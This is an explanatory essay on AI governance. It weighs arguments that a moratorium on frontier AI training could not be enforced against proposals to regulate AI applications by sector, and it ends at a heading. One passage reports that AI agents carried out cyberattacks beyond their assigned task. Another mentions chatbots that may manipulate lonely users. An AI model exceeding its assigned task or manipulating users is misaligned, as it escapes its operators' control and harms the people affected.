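# Whether a moratorium on frontier AI could be enforced, and the case for regulating AI applications instead

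## What a moratorium would stop, and what regulating applications means

A moratorium on frontier AI is a binding halt, temporary or open-ended, to training AI models beyond a stated limit. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026. Scientists, campaigners and some people inside AI companies have called for a halt since March 2023, and three positions have formed in response. One is that nobody could enforce a halt across rival countries and companies. Another is that governments should regulate what people use AI for, sector by sector, and leave training alone. The third is that governments could enforce a moratorium if they decided to have one.

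These positions concern different moments in the life of a model, so it helps to know how a frontier model comes about.

### From chips to a hospital

A developer first needs specialised chips, such as those made by the American company Nvidia, and a data centre to house and power them. The training run starts with pretraining, the most expensive part, in which software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the model is good at predicting a huge body of text and other data. Further training shapes how the model behaves, for instance so that it refuses to help with a chemical weapon. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus in November 2026 that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at Stargate, a data centre in Texas.

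Training compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip does per second, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips each doing 10^15 useful operations per second for five months would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Lawmakers use compute thresholds to set the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a threshold the chips in this example would pass in a little over a day.

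After the run, staff test the model. They may also start using it themselves before any customer can, which is called internal deployment. Much of that use is AI development. According to The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2026 that the company's model Claude had written 80% of the code it runs on. The developer then releases the model by either selling access over the internet or publishing the weights. A model with published weights is called open-weight, and anyone can copy and run it.

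Most people encounter the model later still, inside a product. Suppose a medical software company buys access to a newly released model, trains it further on hospital discharge notes, and sells a tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors in emergency departments. The model's developer and the software company now share responsibility for what the doctor sees. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) calls the developer the general-purpose creator and the software company the "domain specialist". The distinction matters because toxic or stereotyped output can turn up in every product that contains the model, while medical malpractice is a problem only for the specialist's kind of product.

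### Where each kind of rule applies

| Stage of the example | Moratorium | Model rules | Developer rules | Application rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Forbids it above the limit | Apply under some laws | Apply | Do not apply |
| Testing and internal deployment | No new model to test | Apply under some laws | Apply | Mostly do not apply |
| Release | No new model to release | Apply | Apply | Do not apply until someone gives the model a regulated use |
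| Diagnosis tool in the hospital | Older models only | Cover the model inside the tool | Cover the model's developer | Apply |

A moratorium would stop the step in the first row of the example, but the hospital could still use AI. Under the proposal that Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday described to Nautilus, manufacturers would stop making chips capable of training frontier models for perhaps ten years. They would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run finished models to answer questions. The software company could therefore keep selling a tool that runs on an existing model, and would lose only the improvements that a newer model might have brought.

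Model rules apply to a model itself, however it is used. A typical rule would require tests, before release, of whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Legislators have to define which models the rules cover, and they have not settled on a single definition. In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Institute for Law & AI warns that "dual-use foundation models", the term in a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, does not mean the same thing as the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Legislators can use a compute threshold to set a numerical cutoff, but CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues that such thresholds are unlikely to be enough on their own for long, since new methods may use compute differently or need less of it.

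Rules on models also differ in the stage at which they begin to apply. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release on the market. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants US law to apply earlier. His proposals, which Lifland (2026) quotes and answers in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally.

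Developer rules, or entity-based regulation, apply to a company's conduct as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. One such rule would require a developer to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who check whether the company's safety practices work as it describes them. They could inspect those practices even in a month when the company neither trained nor released anything.

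Application rules, also known as use-based regulation, govern what an AI system is used for. In the hospital example, the software company would have to show a health regulator that its tool diagnoses safely, even if the tool ran on a small, old model. David Krueger, a specialist in responsible AI quoted in The Week, says companies should state "clear and well-scoped purposes" for their AI tools and give evidence that the tools are fit for them. He also wants enforceable international limits on AI capabilities, and says the "safest, sanest" option is to stop racing to make AI smarter.

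The software company's further training of the model does not fit clearly into any one of these categories. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that if a developer has trained its model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, a downstream firm could override that training. Such a firm could be treated as the provider of a new model under the AI Act, but the EU's AI Office has indicated that it expects this to apply to very few downstream developers.

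### From a six-month pause to pacing

The first well-known demand for a halt was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general, only for a step back from ever-larger models. They did not specify how to measure "more powerful", which a compute threshold could do.

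No such halt followed, and companies went on to train much more capable models. Nautilus reported that by November 2026 the US and Chinese governments had both refused to slow AI through regulation.

In October 2025 the institute announced a larger demand in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Unlike a six-month pause, this prohibition would have no fixed end date, and one signatory stressed in Asia Times that it was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. Researchers have since drafted treaties to put such a prohibition into practice.

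The 2026 calls that drew the most attention were milder. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not say when anyone should use them. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time.

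The older demand for a moratorium still has organised support alongside the newer one. The Business and Human Rights Centre's site carries the headline *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, and the ten-year proposal from Fithian, Holliday and their co-authors dates from October 2026.

### Halting training, halting release and slowing down

A halt to training prevents a new model from being built, while a halt to release leaves the developer with a finished model that its staff can use to help build the next one and that a thief can copy. The software company in the hospital example gets no new model under either halt. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported a proposal in June that mainly concerned release. Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated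 research, with government power to block models that proved dangerous.

Pacing means slowing frontier development, by agreement or rule, without halting it. Amodei wrote in September that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also said that pacing does not mean stopping, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. One form of pacing is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a developer finishes a significantly more capable model. During that time, the developer could sell the model to the hospital's supplier but could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that such a rule, applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research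 by a median of about two months. The estimate comes from their own model of AI progress, and they consider it highly uncertain.

The line between pacing and halting is less sharp than these definitions suggest. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei has also suggested checkpoints, under which a model that reached a defined level of capability could not be advanced further or put into use until its developer had produced evidence of specific safety properties. A checkpoint would act as a halt for any developer without that evidence, even while its competitors continued.

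Press reports blur the three demands further. The Straits Times ran the headline *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), but the company said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow down. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported on 1 December that Anthropic had delayed the "release" of a new model and, further down, that it had delayed pretraining. Amodei had announced the pretraining delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted that smaller-scale research inside the company continued.

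Amodei has ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, and those that would apply earlier in AI development generally rank as harder. According to The Times of Israel, he considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses the easiest, followed by tests before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The hardest would be a substantial limit on the overall rate of development, or even a pause.

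### The other "AI moratorium"

In US politics, "AI moratorium" also refers to a proposed ban on state AI laws, which would restrict state legislators but would not stop developers from training models. The National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) supports such a ban, arguing that a single federal approach would work better than a patchwork of state rules. Policymakers in Washington usually discuss the idea as federal preemption, and it is still under debate. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas.

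### The dispute at the end of 2026

The Business Times reported on 1 December 2026 that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made US safety legislation more likely. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but asked for a law to slow it. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lifland replied that it would be better to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

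## Why a moratorium is said to be unenforceable

Amodei called a pause "infeasible" in November 2026, returning to an argument he had made that January in *The Adolescence of Technology*. There he wrote that the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian states would carry on, and he knew of no enforcement mechanism that could change their minds.

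By September, the Anthropic co-founder wanted companies to slow down after all. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These reasons concern how dangerous AI has become and don't make a halt easier to enforce, which may be why he still rejects one.

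Other opponents of a moratorium have filled in the argument. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. A halt protects people only if every developer capable of frontier training stops.
2. Training leaves no unique physical trace, whereas inspectors can find an enrichment plant and count a stock of plutonium.
3. Researchers have published the methods, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.
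4. Those who comply lose ground to those who do not.
5. Medicine, science and industry gain so much from AI that voters will not forgo the gains for long.

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, describes three constraints that cover most of the argument that a moratorium is unenforceable. He calls them the verification problem (nobody can check compliance), the self-interest problem (states break agreements when compliance is burdensome) and the beneficial applications problem (too many people want what AI offers). He does not object to rules on how people use AI, which he considers feasible and already under way. In his view, people who speak of "regulating AI" as one project make limits on development look workable by grouping them with these feasible rules.

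### Whether everyone has to stop

If the fear is that someone will build a system nobody can control, it matters little who builds it. A halt that bound every American and European company but left out one capable developer elsewhere would not remove that danger.

How hard a moratorium is to enforce depends on how many developers count as capable. Koonin writes of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, has a narrower group in mind in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He thinks the version of a pause worth answering is a conditional slowdown, triggered by agreed risk thresholds and verified among the "handful of actors" who can build the most capable systems. The two counts differ because hundreds of institutions train AI models of some kind, but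 very few could run 100,000 chips for five months. A moratorium on frontier AI has to bind only those few, at least at first.

The premise is also too strong for a halt meant to gain time. If the leading companies stop and the nearest developer outside the agreement is a year behind, the halt could delay anyone from passing the leaders' present level by up to a year. Amodei's claim that others would be nearly as fast implies that this delay would be small. The premise holds in full for an open-ended ban on superintelligence, because any lead eventually runs out.

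### What an inspector could look for

Koonin ranks nuclear, biological and AI programmes by how easily outsiders can detect them, with nuclear weapons the easiest and AI the hardest.

| Programme | What it needs | What outsiders can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enrichment plants, reactors, reprocessing and test sites; highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Buildings on satellite images, seismic signals, particles in air samples, gaps in an inventory of material |
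| Biological weapons | A sophisticated laboratory, expertise, pathogens or synthetic DNA | Orders for dangerous DNA sequences, large trials on people or animals, a campaign to vaccinate the attacker's own population |
| Advanced AI | Chips, data, skilled staff, published methods | Nothing distinctive, according to Koonin |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can do its work because its inspectors have facilities to enter and material to count. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains that they visit civil power plants and research reactors to make sure that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to military use. Koonin concedes that Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded the system for periods. He adds that AI is making biological weapons harder to detect, since biology models could help someone design new sequences that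 DNA suppliers' screening databases would not recognise.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn contrast AI with nuclear technology in terms of excludability, the extent to which anyone can restrict access to a resource. Plutonium is highly excludable. They write that AI's closest equivalent is the advanced chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of these chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn consider this chokepoint weak and temporary. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect that Chinese companies could in time learn to make their own.

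Koonin goes further and says that a data centre for advertising or weather modelling differs from one that trains a language model "only in degree, not in kind". His example is a model with 70 billion parameters (weights), which a developer trains on a rented cloud cluster and which looks from outside like a weather forecast. But that model is far smaller than anything a frontier moratorium would forbid. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. With 15 trillion tokens, the total is

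6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

With 1,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations per second, the smaller run would finish in about ten weeks. The frontier run described earlier, which uses 100,000 chips for five months, takes roughly 200 times as much computation. Although this is only a difference of degree, it can be large enough for an inspector to tell the two runs apart.

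A narrower version of Koonin's point still holds. Outsiders may know that a huge data centre exists but be unable to tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Whether they could find out is an empirical question. Koonin is pessimistic, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology.

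### Published methods and a laboratory that leaves

The main ingredients of a modern language model are in the open literature. Koonin lists the transformer (the network design behind current models), reinforcement learning from human feedback (further training on people's judgements of a model's answers) and the scaling laws that predict how capability grows with size and compute. For a determined actor, he writes, "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". That is true for capable models, but training a frontier model costs more than almost any credit card's limit.

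Copying also weakens a moratorium less than it first appears to, because a thief who copies a finished model has not trained a new one. But someone who starts from published weights skips the expensive pretraining and can improve the model with much less compute, perhaps staying below the legal limit. Horowitz and Kahn add that better algorithms get more performance out of the same chips. A fixed limit on operations would therefore allow more capable models each year, so this premise is a stronger objection to a long halt than to a short one.

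Koonin has a separate objection to putting examiners inside AI companies, as governments do with banks. He thinks the banking analogy has merit, because examiners can follow fast-moving private decisions that a one-off product test would miss. But a bank cannot escape its supervisor, because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI laboratory needs none of these, so if it found supervision intolerable it could move abroad, spread its work over several countries or publish its model. Publication would be the hardest to undo, since no supervisor can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Koonin's objection is to supervision, but it should apply more strongly to a moratorium, which would burden a laboratory far more than an examiner would.

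But the largest laboratories are less mobile than he suggests. A company that trains in Texas on more than 100,000 chips would have to find another country with the chips, the electricity and a government willing to defy the US government by hosting the work. A small laboratory that rents its computers can leave easily, but stopping it matters less.

### Losing ground, and asking voters to wait

Koonin argues that states keep agreements when they lose little by complying and break them when they lose a lot, and that they would lose a lot by limiting AI. A country at the frontier gains in intelligence gathering, cyber operations and military planning as well as in income, so the temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more decisive in war. The burden would also be uneven, because outsiders could observe whether an open society was complying, while compliance would be "optional", in his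 word, for a state with secret research programmes. The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) makes the same point with the example of the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with developing them.

Amir describes this as a problem of trust, because each government has to slow down today while suspecting that its rival has not. For example, the headline of the September 2026 TechRadar piece *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the American companies' appeal a "Cold War tactic".

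Much of the case that a moratorium is unenforceable rests on the claim that nobody can detect training. If each side could see that the other had stopped, neither would have to take it on trust. A country could still withdraw openly, which no inspector can prevent, and the leader would still see others gradually catch up to the limit. Horowitz and Kahn observe that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so acquiring the first one matters most, while AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance. A little cheating on an AI agreement would therefore bring only a little advantage, but there would always be a reason to cheat slightly more. They allow that superintelligence, if anyone built it, might be more like nuclear weapons in this respect.

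The premise about voters starts from what people would give up. Koonin names better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development, higher crop yields and improved weather forecasts, and says the opponents of restraint would be oncologists, farmers and software developers rather than arms makers. The R Street Institute's writers had heard Cleveland Clinic researchers describe using AI to detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early. Existing tools of this kind would keep working under a moratorium, and some of them have nothing to do with frontier models. People would lose later improvements, but nobody could identify the particular people harmed, so that loss would rally less opposition than Koonin's list implies.

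The US midterm elections of November 2026 are some evidence against Koonin. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which AI and data centres weighed heavily on the choices of more than half of voters. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Koonin had argued in June that the public resists AI's energy use and its role in hiring, policing and media, but that hardly anyone objects to the United States staying at the frontier. The ballot measures fit his reading fairly well. But companies train frontier models in data centres, so voters who object only to the noise can slow frontier development without meaning to. At least one incoming member of Congress, William Lawrence of Michigan,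 campaigned against local data centre development and also called for a pause on AI development.

None of this tests whether voters would tolerate a halt for years while a rival country announced new drugs.

### Problems inside one country

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, Brookings' reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, lists what would go wrong if the US government halted training only within the United States.

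No federal or state body had clear legal authority to order a moratorium. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for instance, is meant to stop deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition, but an FTC moratorium would push companies to act in unison instead of competing. Congress has wide power to regulate commerce, but a company could still challenge a moratorium in court under the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information. A company that had gathered its training data without breaking copyright law or a contract could claim a right to train a model on that data. Brookings calls this argument good but untested.

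The claim about authority looks weaker after June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the order was probably based on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one so broad. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented and reports open questions about its legality. The department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's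 *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

That order governed access to two finished models and did not forbid Anthropic from training another, so it falls well short of the authority a moratorium would need. But it is relevant to Koonin's point about a laboratory that leaves. A company that published its weights would give foreign nationals access to them, and a government willing to issue the June order would presumably try to stop that too.

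Congress could also create the missing authority. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced matching bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, to set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the House version would forbid anyone to train, modify or fine-tune covered systems until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Neither bill has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three milder proposals that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models. A statute would settle which agency is in charge, but it would face the same First Amendment challenge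 as an agency's order.

Companies that agreed among themselves to halt would face a different legal obstacle, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in a reply to Amodei's essay that a few commercially aligned companies cannot write the rules for AI "behind an antitrust waiver", according to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel.

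Brookings did not expect the government to raid companies to enforce a moratorium, and thought the government lacked the staff and technology to check on them. Officials would have to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance, with no easy way to list who should certify. Unless a whistleblower came forward, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect". This argument is persuasive for a rule that covers every university laboratory. If the limit applied only at the frontier, the list of companies would be short, and whistleblowers might be less rare, because the 1,386 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* work at the companies a moratorium would bind.

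Setting the size limit is a harder problem. Brookings asked which metric would define a large system, who would measure it, and whether the halt would cover new techniques that make powerful AI possible with less training. The House bill sets the limit at 10^25 operations, which the head of the new department would adjust every year. At the chip speed used above, 1,000 chips would reach that figure in about four months, so enforcers would have to watch fairly modest clusters. A higher limit would leave them fewer sites to watch but would allow more capable models to be trained below it as algorithms improved. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which governments could not catch training runs. If so, whether a moratorium could be enforced depends on how small a training run it has to stop.

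Brookings' last objection was that people would disagree about what to do when the six months ended. Some would want to extend the halt, some to lift it and others to write different rules, and companies could not plan their hiring or research in the meantime. The House bill replaces the expiry date with a condition, which avoids that dispute but invites another about when a government department counts as fully staffed.

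### Three meanings of "infeasible"

People who call a moratorium infeasible may mean that nobody could check compliance, that there is no lawful way to impose it, or that governments would not keep it up. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* draws part of this distinction when it describes the objection that a pause might be feasible in principle but impossible to sustain in practice.

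There is no technical way to check compliance with a moratorium if a developer could carry out forbidden training without anyone noticing. This could happen if, as some claim, training leaves no distinctive trace. The spread of published methods also makes detection harder by increasing the number of places where someone might train.

The argument that there is no legal way to impose a moratorium rests on the domestic objections, not on the five premises. Most of those objections describe the law as it stood in 2023. Legislators can create an agency or exempt companies from competition law, but they cannot override the First Amendment by statute. The constitutional objection is therefore the one that could last, and no court has ruled on it.

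In the remaining sense, "unenforceable" means politically unsustainable. The argument is that a country that paused would lose ground to rivals and its voters would forgo the benefits of AI. A moratorium could be unenforceable in this sense even if violations were easy to detect, because a country could refuse to admit inspectors. Chatham House judges enforceable agreements untenable for both great powers at present, since the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty and China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes.

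If a moratorium works only when everyone stops, it fails if a single developer escapes detection, wins in court or has a government that refuses to comply. The need for everyone to stop makes each of these problems more serious, but does not by itself show that any of them would occur.

### Impossible, harmful or merely hard

To conclude that a moratorium is impossible, an opponent must assume that everyone has to stop, and must also make a strong claim that violations would go undetected or that the politics would fail. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, noting that five recognised states had the bomb when governments ratified it and four more have acquired it since. Four more nuclear states in over half a century make the treaty a failure only if a few holdouts are enough to defeat it.

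Amodei's January essay is also in tension with this conclusion. He saw no way to make authoritarian states stop, yet he proposed to slow them for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. If democracies can do that, they have at least one means of enforcement. Amir doubts that it works for long, noting that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of the United States tightening its controls. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls give the country imposing them some time before competitors catch up. That might be enough for a pause of limited length, but it would not help enforce a permanent ban.

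The argument that a moratorium would be harmful because it binds only those who comply does not require that everyone must stop. It requires only that some comply, others do not, and the difference matters. If one country halts alone, the argument needs no claim about detection, because that country's rivals never promised to stop. Writers at Brookings and the R Street Institute mainly had this situation in mind. When applied to an international agreement, the argument does depend on cheating going undetected, because a country that discovered a violation could resume training.

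The harm argument also fits poorly with the premise about voters. Koonin says that democracies would genuinely comply, but also that their citizens would soon refuse to continue. If citizens refused within a year, their country would lose only a year. It would suffer a lasting disadvantage only if it kept complying, which he says voters would not permit.

The 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a global pause is unlikely. It separately argues that an enforced global pause would be worse than none, because the institutions needed to police the world's computers would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. The two claims are compatible, but the second assumes that enforcement succeeds. Evidence that governments could enforce limits on AI training effectively would therefore weaken the first claim and make the second more pressing.

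The mildest conclusion is that a moratorium is hard to enforce. This holds if all five premises are true to some extent, so that most capable developers have to join, checking takes effort, and compliance is costly. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, takes this view of a US-Chinese slowdown. It argues that the two governments could verify limits without new technology by placing human inspectors inside each other's AI companies, but that they lack the will to do so. The Associated Press report in The Times of Israel also quotes Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, as calling a slowdown possible "in theory" but the cooperation it would require "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

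## The case for regulating applications, with its comparisons to motors, chips and weapons

Many people who think a moratorium is unenforceable still want governments to regulate AI. They would regulate the last stage of the hospital example, where a company sells a diagnosis tool and a doctor acts on its suggestions. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, told a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023 that the country needs rules on applications and that regulating the technology itself is "ill-advised" (Ng, 2023, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*).

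Ng counts a model as technology, "essentially a piece of math", while it sits in a company's data centre and staff test and experiment with it. It becomes an application once engineers build it into software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis. His distinction would therefore leave training, testing and at least some internal deployment unregulated.

### Why start with the use

The same model can be dangerous in one product and harmless in another. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, said that a model could be "unacceptably risky" in a pacemaker and "completely benign" in a video game, MeriTalk reported in February 2026. Someone who tested only the model could not know where it would be used. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that to certify AI systems before release, regulators would have to foresee every tool a system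 might use, including tools not yet invented. It proposes continuous evaluation in the real world instead, modelled on how governments regulate activities such as driving and practising medicine.

Existing agencies also know their industries and have legal powers over them. Obernolte pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the United States, had already issued thousands of permits for devices that use AI. Oren Etzioni, another computer scientist, made a similar case in *Point: Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* (2018), proposing to leave research alone and have bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission regulate applications. A driverless car, for instance, would have to meet federal vehicle standards and obey traffic law like any other car. He thought a single new AI regulator would probably be unworkable. Some agencies lack staff who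 understand AI, and Obernolte would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, develop a shared "regulatory toolbox" for them.

A sector regulator's knowledge of its industry may not be enough, even with the toolbox. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) argues that the FDA still treats AI largely as a medical device like any other. That approach suited software that did one radiology task and never changed, but it doesn't suit systems that developers keep retraining and whose outputs vary far more than a pacemaker's. One chest X-ray program can identify 124 findings abroad but has US authorisation for only five. A hospital tool built on a general-purpose model is therefore harder for a sector regulator to handle than Obernolte's pacemaker, which is a fairly easy case.

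Regulators can also find the companies that sell AI applications. The hospital's supplier has an address, customers and a product that officials can take off the market. If it moves abroad, it still needs the regulator's approval to sell to hospitals in the country it left. This avoids much of Koonin's objection that an AI laboratory could escape supervision by relocating. But this only helps when there is a seller. If a fraudster runs an open-weight model on his own computer, the police have to find him as they would any other fraudster.

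In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, expects strict licensing of models to be ineffective or counterproductive because it would concentrate power in unsustainable ways. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he argues that the creator of a model, like the developer of a web browser or a word processor, cannot prevent all harmful use. If the law made creators liable anyway, he argues, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to build such tools. He would instead regulate high-risk uses in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

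The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also favors regulating applications. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, which the firm published, Perault (2025) argues that start-ups cannot hire the dozens of lawyers and engineers that large companies can assign to compliance. The firm invests in AI companies, so it stands to gain if developers have fewer obligations. Ng, who runs a fund that helps to start AI companies, says some large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to win licensing rules that would keep newcomers out.

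These writers disagree about how much new law is needed. Perault would mostly enforce existing laws, such as those on fraud and civil rights, and train prosecutors to build cases that involve AI. The American writer Michael Lind (2026) takes a similar view in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, where he says that existing laws and regulations, with modifications, can deal with any threats from AI. Ng and Etzioni want more, including new disclosure duties.

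### From consumer chat to dual-use hazards

If harm depends on use, the rules should be light for some uses and strict for others. In IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, John deVadoss proposed a template that assigns duties at each level of risk, from consumer chat through high-risk uses to dual-use hazards, which are functions that can serve either a legitimate or a dangerous purpose. Other supporters' proposals for regulating applications can be placed on the same scale.

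For consumer chat, such as asking a chatbot to tidy up a letter, Etzioni would require the chatbot to disclose that it is not human and to keep confidential information private unless the person it came from agrees otherwise. He concedes that the privacy rule departs radically from US policy and would need new legislation. Ng would add duties as the number of users grows, much as the US workplace safety agency asks more of large employers. A company whose chatbot talks to 100 million people would have to be more transparent than a research project with 100 testers. Agencies, academics and journalists could get information from the largest platforms that might show, for instance, whether companion chatbots manipulate lonely people for profit.

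The hospital's diagnosis tool belongs among the high-risk uses. Ng wants medical devices to be safe, their makers to be honest about what the devices do, and lending software not to discriminate. Dean Ball, who opposes most rules of this kind, explains why a check before use can make sense for a bank. If the bank trains a model on its past lending, the model may repeat past discrimination, since until 1974 an American lender could refuse a woman a loan unless a man co-signed it. In *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball grants that adopting such a system takes a bank so much time and money that a little extra paperwork "can't be too much harm".

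Application rules are hard to use against dual-use hazards, because someone who wants to make a pathogen will not ask for permission. The duty has to fall on someone else, such as a laboratory supplier who can refuse an order or a developer who can train a model to refuse a request. A duty on the developer would apply however ordinary customers used the model, so it would in effect regulate the model rather than the application. Ng's measure of reach works for disinformation, which does more damage when more people see it, but not for biological attacks, which need only a single user.

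General-purpose models also move between risk levels without anyone changing them. A user who asks a chatbot for help with a letter can go on to ask about the right dose of a drug. If regulators classify chatbots by the most dangerous thing a user might ask, nearly every chatbot is high-risk. If they go by what the company advertises, they miss the question about the drug. Developers can also build an application that falls into a higher level by accident. In Grimm's *Let Europeans use AI*, a Polish doctor needs only a week to make an AI platform that helps patients after they leave hospital, and the EU might count it as high-risk.

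### Koonin's narrow agreements

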